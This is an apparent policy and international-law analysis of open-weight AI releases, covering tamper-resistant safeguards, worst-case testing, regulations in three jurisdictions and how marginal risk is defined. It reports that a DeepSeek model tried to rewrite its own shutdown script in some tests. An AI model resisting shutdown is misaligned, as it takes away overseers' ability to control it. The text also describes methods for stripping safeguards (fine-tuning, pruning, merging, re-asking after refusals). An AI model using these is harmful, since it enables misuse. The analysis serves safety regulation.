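Published figures are a poor guide for a regulator deciding how much fine-tuning a safeguard must withstand. Glarou and Jaggi needed about 100,000 tokens to undo filtering in their largest model, Shilov and colleagues needed at least 85 million in a smaller one, and O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million. The studies differed in their filters, subjects, attacks and definitions of recovery. Two measured how well the model predicted text, and the third measured its answers to exam questions. A required number of tokens would therefore mean very little unless the rule also specified the test.

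A safeguard can also look stronger when its resistance is reported in training examples rather than steps. If each step uses 16 examples, as in *Deep Ignorance*, a defence that survives 10,000 examples has survived only 625 steps. Developers who test their own safeguards choose which attacks to try, and a safeguard that resists one kind may fail against another. Tse and colleagues warn that common evaluation methods can make defences look more durable than they are. According to Casper and colleagues, the lack of standard tests may encourage developers to add superficial safeguards that do well only on the tests they expect.

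A government should therefore have people independent of the developer try to defeat the safeguard, using whatever methods they choose. If they fail, that still doesn't prove the safeguard is secure, because any worst-case evaluation gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could do.

### What is owed when no safeguard is good enough

Filtering hazardous biology out of the pretraining data is probably feasible for a large developer planning a new model. It costs little compared with training, and researchers have published how to do it. But it has to happen before pretraining. If a government first asks about safeguards when the model is finished, it can obtain a filtered version only by making the developer train again from the beginning, at enormous cost. Officials would therefore have to raise filtering while the developer is still choosing its data. A small team that adapts someone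 else's model cannot filter the data that model was pretrained on.

No court has decided what a state owes when the available safeguards are inadequate. One reading is that the state must require the best safeguard available and may then allow publication. Another is that the state owes nothing if no safeguard works. On the strictest reading, the state must prevent publication of any model that remains above a danger threshold.

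A developer might apply every safeguard it reasonably can to two models, and testers might then deliberately modify the finished models. One could still guide a person with basic laboratory training through growing a dangerous pathogen. The other could write scam emails slightly more convincing than a competent criminal's and help adapt existing malware.

The best-safeguard reading rightly holds that a state must use the means reasonably available to it, and developers would know what to do. But it also assumes that once the safeguard is in place, nothing more can reasonably be done. This is false for the pathogen model, since the government could keep the weights unpublished and allow only hosted access. Environmental regulators often take the same approach, requiring a factory to install the best available equipment. That equipment reduces pollution for as long as it runs, whereas a model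 whose safeguard someone has undone may be as dangerous as one that never had it.

The same reading is roughly right for the scam model, but "best" is too high a standard. Strict filtering would remove useful material about computers, and there is little evidence that it would make the model worse at hacking. Refusal training takes few resources and stops casual misuse. It would probably be enough, since the required care depends on the risk.

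Even if no safeguard reliably survives a determined attacker, as the evidence so far suggests, a government can still delay or forbid publication of the weights. The no-duty reading is right that due diligence does not demand the impossible, but it wrongly concludes that the state has nothing to do, because it assumes that changing the weights is the only possible precaution. It would also require less care as a danger became harder to control, although the Court's standard becomes stricter as risk increases.

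Its defenders could reply that a ban is possible but unreasonable, because it would lose the benefits of openness. This reply is persuasive for the scam model. Researchers, clinics and small firms would lose a useful tool, while the extra harm would be modest and banks and email providers could act to limit it. The state would still have to screen the model before concluding this. The reply is much weaker for the pathogen model. Hosted access would preserve some of the benefits, and a version with no virology module might preserve more if it passed the same tests. The possible harm includes many deaths in countries that had no say in the decision.

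The no-release reading needs more premises than the others. The government must be able to stop publication, which a state with suitable laws can do. The risk that remains after the safeguards must be above the threshold, and no milder measure can be enough to bring it below. Withholding the weights must reduce the danger, which depends partly on whether attackers could get the same help from another model. The reduction in danger must also justify the lost benefits. The scam model's remaining risk does not exceed the threshold, so the state may allow its release. The pathogen model seems to satisfy every premise except possibly the one about whether other models offer the same help, which needs separate evidence. Staging the pathogen model's release would not help, because it would postpone the danger from published weights without removing it.

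The state would be in breach for allowing a release that it knew, or ought to have known, was too dangerous, not for the misuse itself. The duty would therefore remain an obligation of conduct rather than of result, even if only a ban could guarantee that nobody misuses the weights.

The lack of a legal threshold is a more serious problem. As a possible structure, Tse and colleagues recommend full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable even after malicious modification, restricted or staged release if it is tolerable with further measures, and suspension if the model crosses a "red line". Their co-author Z.ai publishes powerful open-weight models, so the guidance is hard to dismiss as hostile to openness. But it is not law, and another government could reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

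A strict threshold could also delay the release of the most capable open-weight models for years, especially if their hacking ability makes them dangerous and filtering does not help. Much of the harm from that delay would fall on defenders who need to run a model on their own machines. The case for withholding is stronger for the pathogen model, because software makers can repair the flaws that a hacking model finds, while a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. Either suspension could be lifted if defences improve, because Tse and colleagues make the threshold depend partly on how well society can absorb the harm.

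Filtering the training data can still determine whether a model can be released under the no-release reading, because it may keep the model below the threshold. The state should credit a filter only to the extent that it withstands independent testers' attempts to undo it. If they restore the dangerous ability in an afternoon, officials should judge the release as if the developer had not filtered the data.

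## Laws and developer frameworks as evidence of a common standard

International law sets no danger threshold for publishing a model's weights, so a court deciding whether a government had been careful enough would look at what other governments require and what competent developers do. The climate opinion allows this, even where the practice is not binding.

Used in this way, practice only helps to interpret an existing duty. Claiming that testing before publication has itself become a rule of customary law would be much bolder. Such a rule would bind states even if the no-harm rule did not cover open weights.

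### What would make a practice law

The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions set out the usual test for identifying customary law. State practice must be general, meaning widespread, representative and consistent, and states must follow it because they believe the law requires it, not from habit or convenience. Statutes, official decisions and public statements can be evidence of both elements. A company's conduct is not state practice, though it may help explain what states are doing.

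A developer's safety policy therefore shows at most that a precaution is feasible. OpenAI did a worst-case evaluation of gpt-oss, for example, so a government with a developer of similar size cannot claim that no developer could do one. But company documents are easy to count twice. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* exists partly "to explain how we fulfill our regulatory obligations", so a lawyer who cited both the framework and the regulations would be citing much the same practice twice.

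It is hard to say what a "general" practice would be when very few countries have developers able to train a frontier model. In the 1969 *North Sea Continental Shelf* judgment, the International Court of Justice gave particular weight to states whose interests a rule specially affects. Supporters of a testing duty could argue that agreement between China, the United States and the European Union would come close to establishing a general practice, as long as nobody objected. But the countries whose hospitals and banks attackers might target are also specially affected, and it is hard to read their silence as agreement.

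A common standard of care is easier to show. It requires that the governments overseeing the leading developers, and a fair number of other governments, ask for roughly the same precaution in terms specific enough to follow, and that developers usually take it. The developers' reasons for taking it hardly matter.

Even then, common practice would not settle what is reasonable. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that working radios would have warned the crews about. The court held the owners liable even though the trade had no general custom of carrying radios, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. No international court has to follow that decision, but its logic suits a field where most practice is only a year or two old.

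### What governments require before publication

As of early December 2026, the main texts in the three jurisdictions differ in what they require, who checks and whether they bind anyone.

| Text | Before the weights are published | Who checks | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models with systemic risk and reduce that risk | The developer, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office | Yes |
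| EU Code of Practice | Assess the model under a written safety framework and release it only if the risk is acceptable | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | No, but signing is one way to comply with the Act |
| US framework of June 2026 | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | Federal agencies | No, at least formally |
| US federal proposals of December 2026 | Undergo evaluations, with a power for government to block dangerous models | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | No, none is law |
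| China's Interim Measures of 2023 | Nothing specific to dangerous capabilities | China's internet regulator and other agencies | Yes |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | Self-assessment, with outside verification | The company, third parties and regulators | No |

The EU has the most demanding rules. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

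The EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators and for firms that build on the model. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so developers must evaluate those models even if they publish the weights. The Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market, including developers based in China. Developers do not need a licence or the AI Office's approval of their evaluation results before release. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but this would achieve little once people have copies.

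The details are mostly in the Code of Practice. Its drafting chairs describe it as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, in a statement in *AI Act Documents* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Signatories base release decisions on whether a model's systemic risk is acceptable, according to the institute's comparison of company policies (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Each signatory defines "acceptable" in its own framework, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply.

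The Code also includes precautions that matter particularly for open weights. Signatories must use safeguards sufficiently robust to attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they will distribute the model. Its examples of possible measures include filtering training data and initially withholding the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that anyone who modifies another company's model takes on the provider's duties if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This rule partly covers a small team that makes a published model much better at something dangerous.

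EU law represents the practice of 27 states, but it is limited as evidence of customary international law because it governs access to their own market. Setting rules for that market does not amount to claiming that China or the United States owes the EU a duty to have models tested.

### American practice and American bills

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*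 quotes a description of it as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime".

These episodes show that the US government will stop a release it considers dangerous. They are weaker evidence about open weights, since all the models were closed. The Information reported that, as of early November, the administration was also refusing to release information about the framework. The International Law Commission doubts that conduct other states cannot see contributes to custom, and another government would find it equally hard to use a secret procedure as a model of reasonable care.

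Congress may replace this arrangement. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals that members had put forward by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the strictest pre-release rule, requiring developers to get approval before they release an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

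None of the three would override stronger state laws. California has had such a law in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. It does not define a level of risk at which they must withhold the weights.

American politicians have so far treated Chinese open-weight models mainly as a matter of security and competition. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found in a joint report of November 2026 that the risks were rising as the models became more capable. Its recommendations include building an American alternative, identifying where Chinese models are used, sharing information about threats and working with allies. A government could do all of this without believing that China had broken any legal duty, so the report is weak evidence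 that states accept such a duty.

### China's guidance and its unsettled policy

China's binding Interim Measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Antipov (2026) reports in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on a Russian security news site, that developers of advanced models in China still face no mandatory check for dangerous capabilities.

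More relevant guidance comes from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's most influential AI standards body. Carnegie notes that the previous version of TC260's governance framework was not a binding regulation. The current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), has the backing of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. According to Antipov, the framework still sets no mandatory thresholds for the most powerful models.

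The new text warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safeguards. The warning about open models bears on what China ought to have known. After September 2026, its government could hardly say it had relied on a published model's refusals without realising that users could remove them.

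Officials present the framework as the start of a checking system. In the state broadcaster 央广网's report *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a combination of company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. Wang Zhiwei, a cyberspace official, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional tests of safety guardrails, poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components. Without such tests, the framework is not yet much evidence of what China requires in practice.

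At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping encouraged "open source and openness" and also called for security, controllability and better measures against loss of control. Because of that second call, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with some observers who took the speech as a decision to keep publishing weights whatever the risk. Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness and security. He also infers that officials did not regard the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped them.

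That inference seems right, but it concerns only policy. A claim about custom depends on why a government allows a release. The government may have examined the danger to other countries and found it small, or it may have considered only its own interests.

China may still tighten its rules. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent, and ChinaTalk cites a Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced models. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that two ministries proposed export controls on AI cyber tools in October, though the final catalogue was still pending. If China adopted such limits to protect its technological lead, they would not show that it accepted a duty to protect foreigners.

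### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The most detailed guidance written specifically for open weights is the framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026. Tse and colleagues adapted an earlier, general framework for frontier AI that Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They went through it stage by stage and replaced the measures that stop working when a developer gives up control of the model. The new framework covers only models that approach or match the frontier in a dangerous field.

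Its central demand is worst-case testing, which Tse and colleagues call a necessary step before publication. Testers should fine-tune the model, edit its weights and interfere with its internal activity, and auditors should have full access to it. If the developer relies on a safeguard in the weights, testers should also try to defeat it in many other ways, such as deleting parts of the network, storing the weights less precisely, merging the model with another or training a second model to imitate it. A developer should also repeat the relevant tests after a material change to the training data, the tools the model can use or how it will be released.

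Tse and colleagues also argue that the danger threshold should be lower for an open-weight model than for a closed one. In their scheme, whether a capability is too dangerous depends on where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do and how well society can withstand the harm. Controls on a hosted service reduce the risk, so a capability that is tolerable there may be too dangerous to release with open weights. Tse and colleagues do not specify how much lower the threshold should be, so a government that accepted the principle would still have to decide.

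The framework recommends full release for models in its green zone, restricted or staged release for those in the yellow zone, and suspension for those in the red zone. A green model still needs proper documentation, and its developer should watch for reports of harm. The developer of a yellow model can, for example, give access to vetted researchers or approved users, or offer a hosted service while evaluating the weights. A red model stays suspended until the developer has re-evaluated it.

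The yellow zone differs most from the earlier framework, which relied on identity checks, content filters and deployment oversight for models in that zone. Those safeguards all need a hosted service, so a developer may share a yellow model but should not yet publish it without restriction. If the developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, hosting platforms, defenders and other outsiders must respond.

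The amount of due diligence a model needs depends on how it compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. A model that matches them needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance. A model well below them needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance. This saves effort, but it makes precaution depend partly on what rivals have built, which is a form of the marginal-risk argument.

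For a lawyer, the framework is good evidence that a developer of powerful open-weight models considers worst-case testing and a stricter threshold sensible, but poor evidence that everyone already agrees. Tse and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to manage the risks of open weights, and that nobody had yet set out thresholds specific to them. They also leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to cause harm.

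### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers of open-weight models, published its own policy. According to 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, it assesses hosted access and open weights separately, so permission to launch a hosted service does not carry over to the weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists four areas of concern: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Tse and colleagues' framework, also from China and published within weeks of DeepSeek's, leaves out loss of control because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

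DeepSeek places a model in one of three tiers in each area. The standard procedure applies to a model weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model. If the new model matches or exceeds that one, an ethics committee must approve publication. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that the company must also analyse its red lines, put mitigations in place and consider a phased rollout. At the top tier, where a model reaches the level of leading closed models, DeepSeek may publish the weights only with a documented safety margin below its red lines. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that without that margin, DeepSeek may pause the release, change the version or remove dangerous capabilities.

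The company also tests every open-weight candidate without the safeguards of its hosted service, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This is sensible, because Concordia AI reported about a week before the policy appeared that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails, compared with 12% with them. But the procedure, as ChinaTechNews describes it, removes only external filters, so it falls short of a worst-case evaluation.

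Outsiders will have trouble checking DeepSeek's decisions. The company has set no fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from its own teams, and invites outside experts when necessary. However, the policy keeps the evaluation team independent of the release team, and DeepSeek must state in future model cards which risks it assessed and why it published the model. Those statements should eventually show whether the company follows its policy, which was only a few days old in early December.

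Still, developers' practices have changed quickly. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's comparison listed safety frameworks for five American developers and none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. A year later, DeepSeek had a policy on open weights and Z.ai had co-written guidance for the whole field.

### Releases without published tests

Most releases fall far short of these frameworks. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers, from 2021 to 15 September 2026. Antipov reports that only nine, or 1.1%, had published safety results at launch, and just three documents covered cyber or biological capabilities. Developers published results for another 16 models after release, with a median delay of 42 days. The firm found no published safety tests for 813 releases, almost 95% of the total.

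These figures may make Chinese practice look worse than it is. Developers may have run tests and kept the results private, as Antipov acknowledges. Many of the 857 releases were probably too weak to need a dangerous-capability evaluation, so a low overall percentage does not show that developers neglected the powerful ones. But 93% of the reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering and are among the most capable, had no published results.

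The problem also exists outside China. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta published the weights of its most advanced models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which did not commit the company to disclosing one. They conclude that one company can publish a model after minimal evaluation even if another would consider it too dangerous to release.

In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice said that a customary rule can exist without perfect compliance, provided states generally treat departures as breaches of it. A state that denies breaking a rule, or pleads an exception, tends to confirm that the rule exists. But governments have not generally protested untested open-weight releases as breaches of international law, and the states of origin have not felt obliged to excuse them. These releases have therefore not helped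 to confirm a rule, and it is too early to speak of a custom on any of these precautions.

### How much support each precaution has

Evaluation before publication has the strongest support as a standard of reasonable care. The EU requires it for the most capable models, California requires large developers to publish a summary of their evaluations, and US federal agencies already seek access to models before release. China does not require evaluation, but its official guidance favours it, and two of its leading developers now endorse testing models without the protections of a hosted service. A capable state that allowed the release of an untested frontier-level model would be ignoring a precaution that governments and developers elsewhere treat as normal. It could cite the many untested releases in its defence, but these are better evidence of what developers have done without penalty than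 of what careful developers do.

Laws and developer frameworks provide weaker support for worst-case evaluation than for testing in general. OpenAI has done worst-case evaluation, Tse and colleagues call it necessary, and EU developers have to consider fine-tuning attacks. But DeepSeek's procedure, as described, does not include modifying the weights, and pre-release access in the United States has mainly involved closed models. A claimant would do better to argue that testing only the released version of an open-weight model misses the danger than to argue that most states already require more.

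The evidence for a duty to stage releases is weaker. The EU Code includes delayed publication of weights among possible measures, Tse and colleagues recommend restricted access for yellow-zone models, and DeepSeek must "consider" a phased rollout for models in its middle tier. All three treat staging as an option whose value depends on the model. The American 30-day period gives officials time to test, but it doesn't oblige the developer to begin with vetted users or a hosted service. A government that never considered staging for a borderline model might have to explain itself, but it would not be departing from any common practice if it considered staging and chose immediate publication after rigorous tests.

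The evidence for a common standard is weakest for tamper-resistant safeguards. The EU expects safeguards to be robust enough for the way a developer distributes its model, but the Code does not require a particular technique, and neither American nor Chinese rules require safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues treat filtering training data as a leading defence, but a complaining state could not yet show a general practice of doing so.

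## How marginal risk is defined and measured

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline of what is already available. Developers can rarely show that a capable open-weight model is harmless, so they often argue instead that publishing it will change little because people can already get similar help elsewhere. OpenAI relied partly on low marginal risk when it published gpt-oss, and a government might use the same argument to answer a complaint from abroad. Estimates of marginal risk for the same model can differ greatly depending on the baseline.

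### Where the idea comes from

In October 2023, researchers at MIT studied what open language models could teach a malicious user about pathogens that might cause a pandemic. They concluded that preventing mass harm appeared to require stopping the spread of model weights, but they had not checked how much of the same information was on the internet. RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI then ran studies comparing people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Neither study found that the people with a language model did significantly better, according to Stanford HAI's *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), an article for general readers.

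That December, Bommasani, Kapoor and co-authors published a policy brief urging people to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024). The advice became a method in a longer paper two months later. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase society's risk from deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. Their method has six steps:

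1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, meaning harm that open models would add and existing defences would not absorb.
5. Assess how easily people could build new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

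Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to fake sexual images of real people. The existing risk was high, since people had long used Photoshop for this and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 such images with older techniques. They still found considerable marginal risk. Users could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and once someone shared the fine-tuned model, people with no technical skill could use it. Many of these models ran on a phone or laptop, so stopping their spread was unrealistic.

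Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about finding software flaws automatically. They called the marginal risk low because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model, attackers already had good tools for this, and defenders could use the same ones. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

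The evidence behind that judgement is now out of date. The *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 exploited the gap between when a security fix is published and when users receive it. The model turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The method still works, but an analyst following it today would fill in several steps differently. Stanford HAI's 2024 article warned that minimal marginal risk then did not rule out risk later.

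### The formula, and what to put in it

Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk in words. As a formula, it is:

marginal risk of m, given S = R(S with m) − R(S)

Here m is the new model, S is everything already available to attackers, and R is the expected harm over some period, such as the number of serious incidents expected in a year. Absolute risk is the total risk from the model's capabilities, regardless of what else is available. If ten published models can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen, an eleventh with the same ability has a high absolute risk but perhaps almost no marginal risk.

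The following invented figures show how much the choice of S matters. Each is the number of serious cyberattacks of one type expected in a year, assuming attackers would prefer the new model to anything else they could get.

| Already available (S) | R(S) | R(S with m) | Marginal risk of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Web search and closed models with safeguards | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Web search, closed models and older open weights | 6 | 7 | 1 |

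The developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of one attack a year, and a critic could truthfully report five.

Comparing a model with web search shows whether AI adds to a danger. This is the right test for a claim like the MIT one, but it is little help in judging the risk of one more release when many language models already exist.

Comparing an open model with closed models requires estimating how well the closed models' safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed model is safe, because users sometimes get past its protections. In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent the most an attacker might get by tricking the ordinary version or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. This baseline favors the developer because it assumes the closed model's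 safeguards always fail.

When the baseline is other open-weight models, testers have to modify those older models as thoroughly as the new one. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do this for every rival model, which made the baseline too low and tended to exaggerate how much gpt-oss added.

For a decision about publication, the baseline S should be what attackers would have if the developer did not publish, which can include a hosted version of the same model. If a government is choosing between a hosted service and downloadable weights, the marginal risk is whatever the weights add to the risk from the service. Kapoor and colleagues allow for hypothetical baselines of this kind. The baseline may also have to include models that other developers are about to publish. This is the claim of counterfactual availability, that the same capability is, or soon would be, available from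 another source.

### Three illustrative calculations

Suppose there are 10 expected incidents a year, and eight developers publish models one after another, each raising the risk by 10% over its level just before that release. Expected incidents rise to about 21.4 a year (10 × 1.1⁸). The first release adds 1.0 incident a year and the last adds about 1.9. The total increase, about 11.4 incidents a year, is the cumulative risk. A rule that allowed any release raising the risk by up to 10% would have approved all eight. A rule that capped expected incidents at 15 a year would have stopped the fifth release.

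The marginal figures in this example are correct and add up to the cumulative risk. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so the figure for any one release covers only part of the total increase.

In another case, two companies in different countries publish equivalent models on the same day. Releasing either model or both raises the expected number of incidents from 3 a year to 8. Given the other's release, each model has a marginal risk of 8 − 8 = 0, but together they add 5 incidents a year. Each company can correctly say that withholding its own model would have made no difference, although withholding both would have prevented the increase.

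One way to divide the responsibility is to average what each model adds over the orders in which the models could have appeared. Each model adds 5 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so each gets 2.5. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It divides blame but doesn't measure what either company's own decision would change.

Marginal risk also depends on how much sooner a release makes a capability available. Suppose a developer publishes a model that another developer would have matched with open weights five months later. If the capability leads to 0.2 expected incidents a month, the earlier release adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 expected incident. The marginal risk is therefore lower if the capability would have come out anyway, but it is not zero. Whether one more incident is tolerable depends on its severity, since a stolen customer database may be acceptable where an epidemic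 would not be.

This estimate is sensitive to uncertainty about when the rival model will be released. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it appears after five months and a 20% chance that it takes 25 months. The expected addition is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 incidents, more than half of which comes from the less likely case. The calculation also assumes the same monthly incident rate whenever the capability arrives. If defenders would have used the five months to repair their systems, the early release adds more incidents than calculated, because later attacks would have been less successful.

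### How far open weights lag behind

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Analysts usually measure it from the earliest closed model with the same test score as the open-weight model.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst with no security background could solve to ones that normally need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

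The institute also tested GLM-5.2 on the simulated company network from the Kimi K3 tests. It got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The overall estimate is therefore a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A model may also stall in a network because it loses track of a long plan, not because it lacks hacking skill. The testers did not try to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The figures also could not show whether open-weight models would soon make the same large jump in hacking skill that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

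GLM-5.3 came close to doing so within weeks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that it scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity tests, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 and 165 for the two April models. The resulting lag is six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Some scores on the index come from only a few tests.

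AISI counted the time between release dates, whereas Epoch AI counted back from October, so comparing their figures directly does not show that the gap widened. Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 28 August, only five to six months after GPT-5.4 came out.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability, both at release and later. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days. Several major open-weight releases since 2024 were two to six months behind on the day they came out.

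Other estimates of the lag in general ability are similar. Epoch AI put the average at about three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it found an average lag of four months since January and compared the gap to the difference in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A few months can therefore represent a large difference in what a model can do.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test is public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suspected that this happened with Kimi K3 in issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. If Clark is right, public scores understate the lag, and a developer who cites them to show that a model adds little over its rivals may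 be comparing two inflated scores.

### Why a lag is not availability without safeguards

An open-weight model that matches a four-month-old closed model gives attackers more than the closed model did. The closed model was available through a service whose provider could refuse requests, notice suspicious patterns and close accounts, so its release does not show that criminals could use its capabilities freely.

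The difference is greatest for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to trusted defenders. Most criminals never had access to it, so it was not part of S for them. When GLM-5.3 approached its level in August, the relevant comparison was therefore with the best model they could already use. Fasano and colleagues report that the simple tricks that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on Claude models with safeguards in place. Their employer sells Claude models, but other testers have also found weak safeguards in open-weight models. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers simply asked again a few times.

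AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare before today's best hacking skills may become available without the same safeguards. This only makes sense if closed models are less useful to attackers than open ones.

Some attackers bypass a closed model's safeguards or use stolen accounts, so keeping a model closed does not fully deny them its capabilities. An estimate of the marginal risk of open weights should therefore measure how much time, money and skill attackers need to get the same help from a closed model, and how likely they are to be caught. Few published comparisons do this. Without those measurements, the baseline should still include the closed model, but should not assume that attackers can use it freely.

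The calculation about bringing a capability forward should use the time until another developer would publish equally capable open weights, rather than the lag behind closed models. In mid-October, seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, it was still the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. Seven weeks is therefore a rough minimum for GLM-5.3, assuming that competitors would have acted the same way if Z.ai had held back and that no open-weight model outside the index was as good. At the hypothetical rate of 0.2 incidents a month, that minimum comes to about 0.3 incidents.

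The marginal-risk argument assumes that one developer's release does not affect what other developers do. But a competitor may hurry its own release in response, or train its next model partly on the released model's output. The first developer would then have helped create the availability it cites to defend its release.

### How the idea appears in rules

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety policy that defines the "High" level used in the gpt-oss study, included a marginal-risk clause. It allowed OpenAI to lower its required safeguards if another developer released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protections. OpenAI first had to confirm rigorously that this had happened and conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the adjustment publicly and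 keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The clause covers cases where a rival fails to put safeguards in place, since one company's safeguards do less good when another's are missing. The condition that OpenAI remain more protective is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. It should keep companies from becoming less protective than the worst of them, but it does not stop them all from settling just above that level.

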